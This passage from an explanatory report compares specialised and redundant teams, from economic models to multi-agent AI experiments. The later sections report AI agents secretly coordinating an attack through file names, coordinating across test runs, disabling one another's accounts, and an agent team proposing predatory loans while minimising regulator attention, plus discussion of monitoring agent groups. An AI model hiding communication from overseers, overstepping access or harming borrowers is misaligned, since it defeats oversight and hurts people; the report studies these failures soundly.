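where d is the average distance of demand from its mean, as a fraction of the mean. The share rises as plants become less reliable. With d at 0.3, it is 92.5% if plants never fail and 95.6% if they fail 30% of the time.

That result overstates how well the loop performs, because unreliable plants also leave total flexibility with less capacity to share out. If the firm builds enough extra capacity for the plants still working to meet demand on average, the loop's guaranteed share falls from 92.5% to 81%. When many plants fail, a loop cannot use spare capacity as well as a fully flexible system. Plants that make one product each do much worse, with a guaranteed share of 64%.

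The loop still saves a lot of capacity. Suppose plants fail 10% of the time, d is 0.2 and a firm wants to meet 90% of demand on average. Separate plants may need capacity equal to twice the expected demand, while a loop needs at most 1.08 times. To meet 95%, the loop needs at most 1.28 times. Separate plants can't guarantee 95% with any amount of capacity, because a product whose only plant has failed sells nothing. Chen and colleagues add that when disruptions are frequent, giving each plant a third product may achieve the same service with less capacity.

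It may also be worth leaving some gaps deliberately. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Reducing the Risk of Supply Chain Disruptions* compares a company with a single supply chain to an oil tanker with only one hold, and recommends dividing the chain into segments or regions. For example, a carmaker can use fewer common parts across its models so that one bad part doesn't lead to a recall of all of them. This is compatible with the case for long loops, which let idle capacity reach a shortage. But agents who work on more of one another's products can also put faulty parts into more of them.

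### Fixed rules or local discretion

This report has so far treated wider skills as a precaution that has drawbacks for the group. *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) gives a reason to choose broad roles even if nobody ever fails.

Agents learn things on the job that their colleagues don't know. An organisation can tell them to ignore this knowledge and follow a fixed plan. Everybody then knows what everybody else will do, so narrow roles cause no confusion. If the organisation instead lets agents use their discretion, they have to keep one another informed. Dessein and Santos cite an account of camera design at Kodak, where separate groups worked from the same basic design but made changes, often improvements, without telling the others, so the parts usually didn't fit together at the end.

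In their model, a product needs n tasks and each agent does t of them. Every task should suit local conditions, which only the agent doing it can see, and should also fit the other tasks. Let φ be the importance of adapting to local conditions, β the importance of fitting the tasks together, and c the chance that a message between two agents gets through. An agent coordinates its own tasks perfectly, so only the other n − t can go wrong. The best compromise is to act on a share

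s = φ / (φ + β(n − t)(1 − c))

of any difference between local conditions and the plan. If the plan assumes 100 and conditions call for 110, an agent with s at 40% aims for 104. The cost per task is

φσ²(1 − s) + h(t),

where σ² is the variance of local conditions and h(t) is the labour cost, which rises as agents take on more tasks. Broader roles raise s and so reduce the first term, but they increase the second.

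The next table uses the labour costs from one of their examples, with 12 tasks, a variance of 2 and no communication, for two values of φ.

| Importance of fitting tasks together (β) | Best tasks per agent, φ = 0.4 | Share acted on | Best tasks per agent, φ = 1 | Share acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 97% | 1 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 83% | 6 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 40% | 6 | 63% |
| 1 | 1 | 4% | 12 | 100% |

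When tasks hardly affect one another, agents can specialise fully and do as they see fit. As β rises, mismatches do more harm and the organisation gives each agent more tasks. This usual prediction agrees with Becker and Murphy, who find that higher coordination costs always reduce specialisation.

But if adapting is not very important (φ = 0.4), the organisation eventually stops giving agents much discretion. They then follow the plan almost exactly, which leaves little to coordinate and no reason for broad roles. Tighter interdependence therefore leads to more specialisation. An assembly line is the standard example, with very narrow jobs, tightly linked tasks and a script for every movement. Becker and Murphy's model can't produce this result because it takes the cost of coordination as given, whereas here the organisation can avoid most of that cost by adapting less.

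If adapting matters enough (φ = 1), following a fixed plan works too poorly and one agent ends up doing everything. The switch from a single task to all of them can be abrupt. With φ at 0.4 and β at 1, the best role is one task when the variance of local conditions is below about 2.4, and all 12 tasks when it is higher. No role in between is ever best, because an agent with a broader role has more freedom to adapt, which makes it worth broadening the role further.

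Better communication can also make roles broader. Since β appears in the formula only as β(1 − c), raising c from zero to 90% has the same effect as dividing β by ten. In the last row of the table, this increases the number of tasks per agent from one to six for an organisation with φ = 0.4. Dessein and Santos use this to explain why many firms introduced broader jobs and more teamwork just as information technology was making it easier to coordinate specialists.

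The evidence they cite is suggestive. A study of 197 units in an employment agency found that units with more uncertain work relied more on meetings and less on rules. A comparison of Japanese and American firms found more specialisation where tasks were more interdependent, but the result was significant only at the 10% level. Both findings are correlations, and other differences between the units or firms could explain them.

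In this model, a poor fit between tasks does some harm but never halts production, and no agent ever fails. The choice between broad and narrow roles still affects how much a group loses when an agent does fail. Agents with several tasks each have more of the skills needed to cover for a colleague, while an organisation that relies on scripts and single-task roles has to arrange backup separately. An earlier version, *The Demand for Coordination* (2003), adds managers who update the rules, and finds that a large management and narrow roles go together. Such a group can respond to changes without giving each agent much discretion, but it still needs someone who can take over when an agent fails.

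Dessein and Santos also assume that all agents share the organisation's goal. They expect agents with their own goals to adapt too much, since others bear part of the resulting loss, and to put too little effort into communication. Discretion also makes it harder to detect a change in an agent's goal. Colleagues who know exactly what a script requires can see at once when an agent departs from it, but an agent free to respond to conditions that only it can see can cite those conditions to justify almost anything it does.

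## What experiments on teams of AI agents show

A language model is an AI system that writes text and program code. Copies of one model all start with the same skills and keep them without practice, whereas people have to practise a second skill to keep it. An operator can turn a copy from a programmer into a tester by giving it new instructions, called a prompt. The model usually doesn't change while it works, so a copy doesn't get faster at a task by repeating it. Since the copies don't differ in practice or talent, a generalist should do as well as a specialist unless something else favours narrow work.

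Specialisation may help because each agent has less text to keep in view. Montazeri, Feng and Sha (2025), in *PublicAgent*, argue that a model's attention is spread more thinly as questions, data and earlier results accumulate, so an agent that handles a whole job makes more mistakes than one that sees only its own stage. Narrow roles limit this accumulation, but the agents then have to explain things to one another. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that for an AI agent, passing on the background to a piece of work takes about as much work as doing it.

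### Teams of specialists against one generalist

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built teams of agents that all ran on the same fixed model and differed only in their prompts. Each agent was limited in some way, for example to one tool, to short answers, or to one kind of step, such as planning or checking. At each step, the agents whose prompts told them they could contribute entered an auction. The highest bidder acted, paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it, and collected any reward. An agent could therefore earn money by leaving the work in a state that others would pay to continue. Altered versions replaced the agents that ran out of money, and the richest agents produced modified copies of themselves.

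The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three tests.

| Test | One agent with full access | Team, average run | Team, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 51.9 | 43.9 | 57.0 |
| Questions about company filings | 45.0 | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| Open-ended scientific questions | 1.8 | 8.5 | 20.0 |

The best team runs beat the single agent in every area, but the average run did worse than the single agent in mathematics. Unlike the single agents in the first two rows, the teams had evolved over many training tasks. On company filings, a rival system whose agents had full access and improved by sharing experience scored 50%, so training, rather than roles, may explain much of the team's lead there.

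On the same test, Qi and colleagues added a generalist agent with all four tools to the specialists. The generalist multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single copy, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. The generalist's prompt had accumulated broad instructions, while the specialists' prompts contained more precise rules for when to act, which fits the explanation based on attention. But the generalist never disappeared completely. The auction also shows only which agents won the right to act, not how many answers the team would have lost without specialists.

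Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, give a reason why the answer should vary from job to job. They used simple search programs instead of language models. Each group had 32 numbers to set, shared equally among two to 16 agents, and earned a score between 0 and 1 that depended on all of them. Every agent set only its own numbers, so even the "generalists" had separate roles. What varied was how many of the other agents' numbers an agent could take into account. These are the results for groups of eight:

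| How far an agent could look from a number's current value | Score if agents ignore each other | Score if each considers all the others | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of its range | 0.956 | 0.896 | 11 and 14 |
| 1% | 0.937 | 0.873 | 76 and 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.628 | 0.674 | 97 and 91 |

A generalist agent, which considers every agent's numbers, has a much larger space to search on the same budget. When agents can search far, generalists sample that space poorly, and agents that ignore each other do 6.7% better. When agents can search only nearby, they mainly need to estimate which direction leads to improvement, and knowing the others' numbers improves that estimate enough to put generalists 7.3% ahead. Knowing about the others also helped in tasks that required coordination but did harm in tasks with competing aims. Agents that tried changes at random showed the opposite pattern at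 the 10% setting, so the result depends on how agents search.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion for language models. Performance depended on whether the form of coordination suited the task, and a poor match made it worse. The study compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, covering six sets of tasks and models from three developers, and kept the tools, prompts and computing power the same.

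### Finding flaws and building a game

Anthropic tested teams of agents on two jobs, one where agents can use each other's advice and one where they need each other's work. In the first, 45 agents running on the model Claude Mythos Preview looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They shared a forum, chose where to search, built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. They found 266 flaws while writing 27 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model produces), or about ten per million. Agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws in 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million.

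Roughly half of the flaws the team found lay outside the directories where the lone agents had to look. Within those directories, Anthropic judged the team and the lone agents about equally efficient. So the team gained mostly from being free to search where flaws were easy to find, and it's unclear how much its specialised roles added. These roles also made the agents depend little on one another, because each flaw found is a complete product. If one agent had stopped, the others' finds would have kept their full value, unlike the Q-maker's loose parts.

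The other job was to build a browser-based fantasy game. Swarms of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to do it. Some swarms formed their own teams, some received prescribed teams such as programmers and play testers, and some took assignments from an agent that Anthropic had made chief executive. The three arrangements did about equally well, but all the games were bad, so the results can't show which arrangement is best.

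In the swarms of 80, agents on the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 changes to the shared program, but most were never accepted, often because they conflicted. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each kept to its own files. Becker and Murphy's historians reduce the need for coordination in the same way. Only the Sonnet 5 agents worked on one another's files and still got most of their changes accepted.

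Agents also use tokens to coordinate. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use by teams that developed web applications. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. But the team size that uses the fewest tokens per agent is not necessarily the one that produces the most.

Dividing knowledge among agents can do more harm than dividing work. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and distributed the facts so that those known to all four favoured the worse option. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups on the model Mythos 5 did so in about 85% of cases, and groups on other models in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance. The specialisation gain was therefore negative, even though every agent was working as planned.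 As often happens in human groups, agents kept quiet about facts that only they knew, or stopped pressing them once the others agreed.

### What happens when a role is missing

The PublicAgent system answers questions from public data, such as which neighbourhood in New York has the worst air pollution. One agent makes the question precise, another finds a dataset, another analyses it, and another writes the report. An orchestrator passes the work between them. Montazeri and colleagues removed one agent at a time, left the orchestrator to compensate, and had a separate model compare the resulting report with the full team's. They did this for 50 questions and five models. The table shows how often the full team's report was judged more complete, for three of the models.

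| Missing role | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o Mini | GPT OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding data | 84% | 96% | 100% |
| Analysis | 80% | 88% | 96% |
| Writing the report | 63% | 68% | 100% |
| Making the question precise | 74% | 74% | 98% |

Montazeri and colleagues conclude that the task fails completely without an agent to find or analyse data, while losing the report-writer or the question-clarifier only lowers quality. That is plausible, since a report needs data to be worth anything, but a good analysis is still useful if it is written up roughly.

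The paper's evidence for complete failure is weaker than it looks. It reports between 243 and 280 instances of complete failure for each of the two essential roles, but 50 questions and five models give only 250 runs per missing role. The count comes from the judge's explanations, so it probably includes some failures more than once. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, reports produced without the analysis agent also matched or exceeded the full team's in completeness on at least a fifth of the questions. The orchestrator therefore had some ability to fill in for a missing agent, even in an essential role.

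A win rate also doesn't measure how much worse the losing report is. If a judge prefers the full report 98% of the time, the other report may be useless or only slightly worse, so nobody can use these figures to calculate the loss from a single failure. In ordinary use, an operator whose analysis agent crashed could start another copy with the same prompt and tools within seconds. The removal test doesn't allow this replacement, so it measures what the role's instructions and tools contribute, and provides little evidence about how long the role would stay unfilled.

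### One agent that gets things wrong

An agent that keeps working but makes mistakes is harder to replace than one that stops, because someone has to notice the mistakes first. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) inserted errors into agents' messages in six systems and on four kinds of task. Performance fell by 5.5% in teams where one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two structures without such a hierarchy. Letting agents challenge each other's output and adding an inspector corrected up to 96.4% of the errors. These results come from models that are now more than two years old.

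*ResMAS* (2026) continues this work with agents that fail at random. It finds that teams withstand such failures better than a single agent, and that their resilience increases with the number of agents and links between them. One would expect this if the agents can repeat or correct each other's work, but not if each agent supplies a different essential part.

Links also help only if agents use them to check what they hear. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs with recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The agents acted for different people or organisations, and each had documents, tools or permissions that the others couldn't see. No agent could finish the job alone. The jobs ranged from assembling a legal file, where all the agents had the same aim, to negotiations between buyers and sellers.

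No agent in these runs went back to a source unprompted to check a colleague's factual claim. One agent said it had no web access, although it could have fetched pages another way, and its colleagues believed it and stopped trying. In an antitrust case, the lead agent listed an expert's report as missing, although a colleague it had never contacted had the report. Whether agents contacted a colleague depended mostly on whether they learned from the task's wording that the colleague had something they needed.

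Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that such a team is as reliable as its least reliable member, but it can be even less reliable. Suppose a result needs correct facts from three agents that are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The probabilities multiply, as in Kremer's O-ring model, so the result is right only 73% of the time.

Agents did catch errors when the procedure forced a check, for instance when a program compared two results and reported a failure because they differed. A reviewer was less useful without the authority to enforce its decisions. In one software release, the security agent marked a malicious package as blocked, but the release engineer shipped it anyway. Shekkizhar and colleagues mostly labelled the runs automatically and had people check the important cases, so their work shows which failures occur but not how common each one is.

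Anthropic found more vigilance in a test where agents didn't have to search for evidence. A listener chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report. When the liar lied often, agents running Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while accuracy on Sonnet models fell to 62%. Giving two agents some of the same information therefore provides a check that narrow, separate roles lack, at least with a model good enough to use it.

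Agents with conflicting goals can do damage even when none of them needs another's work. Anthropic told three copies of a model, each able to do the whole job, to rewrite the same program in three different programming languages, and didn't tell them about one another. They soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, disabled each other's accounts, and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, but with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled. Working independently protects an agent if a partner is absent, but agents also need separate workspaces to protect them from a partner's interference.

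### A team in which no single agent fails

A team can also produce a bad result even when none of its agents has stopped, made a factual mistake or acquired a new goal. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model, mostly Anthropic's Opus 4.1. They used 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with ethics. Ten were consultancy jobs based on cases where US agencies had taken action against companies, and two were software projects. On average, the teams scored higher for business and lower for ethics, which Shen and colleagues define by the published principles that Anthropic trains its models to follow.

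In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. In a shorter account of the work, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent refused to target the most profitable borrowers because that would be predatory lending. It suggested programmes to improve customers' finances instead, and scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in poor areas, offering them loans with automatic refinancing, and minimising attention from regulators. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

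Judging by the transcripts, dividing the work seems to have kept most agents from considering the ethical question. An agent that had to search the web or forecast revenues did so and left the purpose of the project to others. Agents with broader roles raised concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored them and then left them out of later emails. The team could finish without the objectors, so their refusal did not stop the project. An agent whose part was indispensable could have halted it, so the dependence that makes hold-up possible can also give an honest agent a veto.

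Single agents scored higher on ethics than teams, partly because they refused more often and a refusal received a perfect score. When Shen and colleagues left out all refusals, the gap shrank by only about a fifth, from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a scale from 1 to 7. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing where they came from also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

Having roles doesn't always produce this effect, however. With the newer model Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in a task about treating hospital patients, but stayed at 0.14 in a task about recommending news. Two models from OpenAI showed little or no gap. Structure made little difference among 90 differently organised teams, so using a newer model helped more than reorganising the team would have.

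### When one cause stops both agents

Copies of one model share its flaws, so a single fault can stop several at once. Such common-cause failures change how specialised and independent production compare.

Suppose that in the two-part example, something fails at the start of the day on 10% of days. The specialists make 46 products on the other days and none on these, so they average 41.4 whether the failure hits one agent or both. The independent agents make 44 on a normal day, 22 if one of them fails and none if both do. Their average therefore depends on the share c of failures that hit both:

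44 × 0.9 + 22 × 0.1 × (1 − c).

| Share of failures that hit both agents | Average output, specialised | Average output, independent | Specialise if the chance of any failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 41.80 | 8% |
| 25% | 41.40 | 41.25 | 11% |
| 50% | 41.40 | 40.70 | 15% |
| 75% | 41.40 | 40.15 | 27% |
| All | 41.40 | 39.60 | 100% |

If every failure hits only one agent, independent production averages 0.4 more products a day than specialising. If half of the failures hit both agents, specialising averages 0.7 more, because independent agents also produce nothing on days when both fail. The two arrangements are equal when about 18% of failures hit both. If c is the share of failures that hit both agents, specialising gives the higher average when the chance of a failure is below 1/(12 − 11c).

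These figures are for a fixed number of bad days. If each agent instead fails on 10% of days, whatever the cause, the independent pair averages 39.6 products a day whether or not the failures coincide, because each agent makes 22 products on 90% of days. The specialists need both agents working on the same day, so they average 37.3 if the failures are unrelated and 41.4 if both agents always fail together. They overtake the independent pair once about 61% of one agent's failures coincide with the other's.

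Running the two agents on different models can therefore backfire. For independent agents, it reduces the share of days with no output from 10% to 1% and leaves the average unchanged. For specialists who can't replace each other, a fault in either model stops production, so their average falls from 41.4 to 37.3 products. Different models are worthwhile again if the specialists have full fallback ability, because they then average 41.2 products and make nothing on only 1% of days.

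### How often models fail together

Copies of the same model often make mistakes together, partly because some cases are harder for all of them. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested copies of several models in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Three copies of a model each interpreted the same teammate, and all three were wrong together far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. For Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini, the whole excess arose because some teammates are harder to interpret than others. But copies of Opus 5.5 were wrong together 1.66 times as often as the difficulty of the case and the model's accuracy would predict.

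More accurate models also share more of their errors with other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer more often if both were accurate overall, or if they had the same developer or basic design. Even models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance would explain, according to evidence cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

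Comparing models in pairs may still understate the risk that they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to how often pairs fail together predicted half as many. But 17 is a small number, and if a problem's official answer is wrong, every model could be marked wrong without sharing a weakness.

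Copies also make the same choices when there is no right answer. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their version of the code the same name. The matching names were harmless, but agents that all act the same way can use up a shared resource. When agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, each found it sensible to keep asking, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Dividing the work differently would not have prevented this, because independent and specialised agents would have used the same queue. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

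### Agents that change their behaviour together

Recent incidents suggest that copies can also abandon their assigned goals together. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), a review for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson discusses an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately on a test of their hacking skills, but they used file names in a compromised internal system as a hidden message board to exchange methods of attack. Some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing the same.

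Although production was independent, with each of these agents doing its own task and needing no other agent's part, the agents did not behave independently. Similarly, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. Anderson infers that when one copy starts to misbehave in a particular situation, others are likely to follow.

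Anderson describes two ways this could happen. Agents may pick up a bad idea from each other, or they may all read something in a shared environment, such as a developer's main codebase, that changes their behaviour in the same way. Cutting off contact prevents only the first. Independent agents have an advantage there because they can work without contact, while specialists have to exchange at least their parts.

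The strength of either effect is uncertain. The agents that found the message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easy to persuade. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the test and used models that refused fewer hacking requests than usual. Anderson calls some of his claims speculative and cites a study that found the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy to contain. He recommends that the system watching a group of agents run on a different model, preferably from another family. The evidence on shared errors supports this, but it also suggests that even a different developer's model will miss some of the same things.

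### Long runs and lost skills

The experiments are too short to show the slow effects that economists have found after a colleague's death. Anthropic's game-building agents had 12 hours, and its agents with conflicting goals had four. Small German firms took up to two years to replace a worker who had died, and inventors had still not recovered eight years after a partner's death.

A fixed model doesn't forget how to do another agent's role, but an agent that works for months may accumulate notes, tools and knowledge of its colleagues' habits that a fresh copy lacks. The agents that searched for security flaws began building tools much sooner than that. If this material stays in one agent's workspace, the team can lose it when that agent stops. Operators can save and copy files far more easily than a firm can preserve a worker's experience, so these losses should be easier to prevent if someone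 plans ahead.

Lost skills would become a problem if developers trained copies of a model separately for their roles. Qi and colleagues changed only the prompts and suggest changing the models themselves as a next step. Specialised training might make each agent better at its own role and worse at the others'. Copies can now cover for one another without extra training, but that ability would then have to be maintained, as it does in people.

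The removal tests also don't show how well the remaining agents adapt. The PublicAgent test removed a role before the task began, and Qi and colleagues froze their teams for the final tests, although their auction kept replacing failed agents during training. Removing a successful specialist halfway through a run and counting the tasks until scores recovered would show how long the team takes to fill its role. To compare that loss with independent production, researchers would also need to give whole tasks to the same number of copies, stop one at the same point and count the finished work. Repeating both runs with a fault in the shared model would show how much of the independent team's advantage remains.
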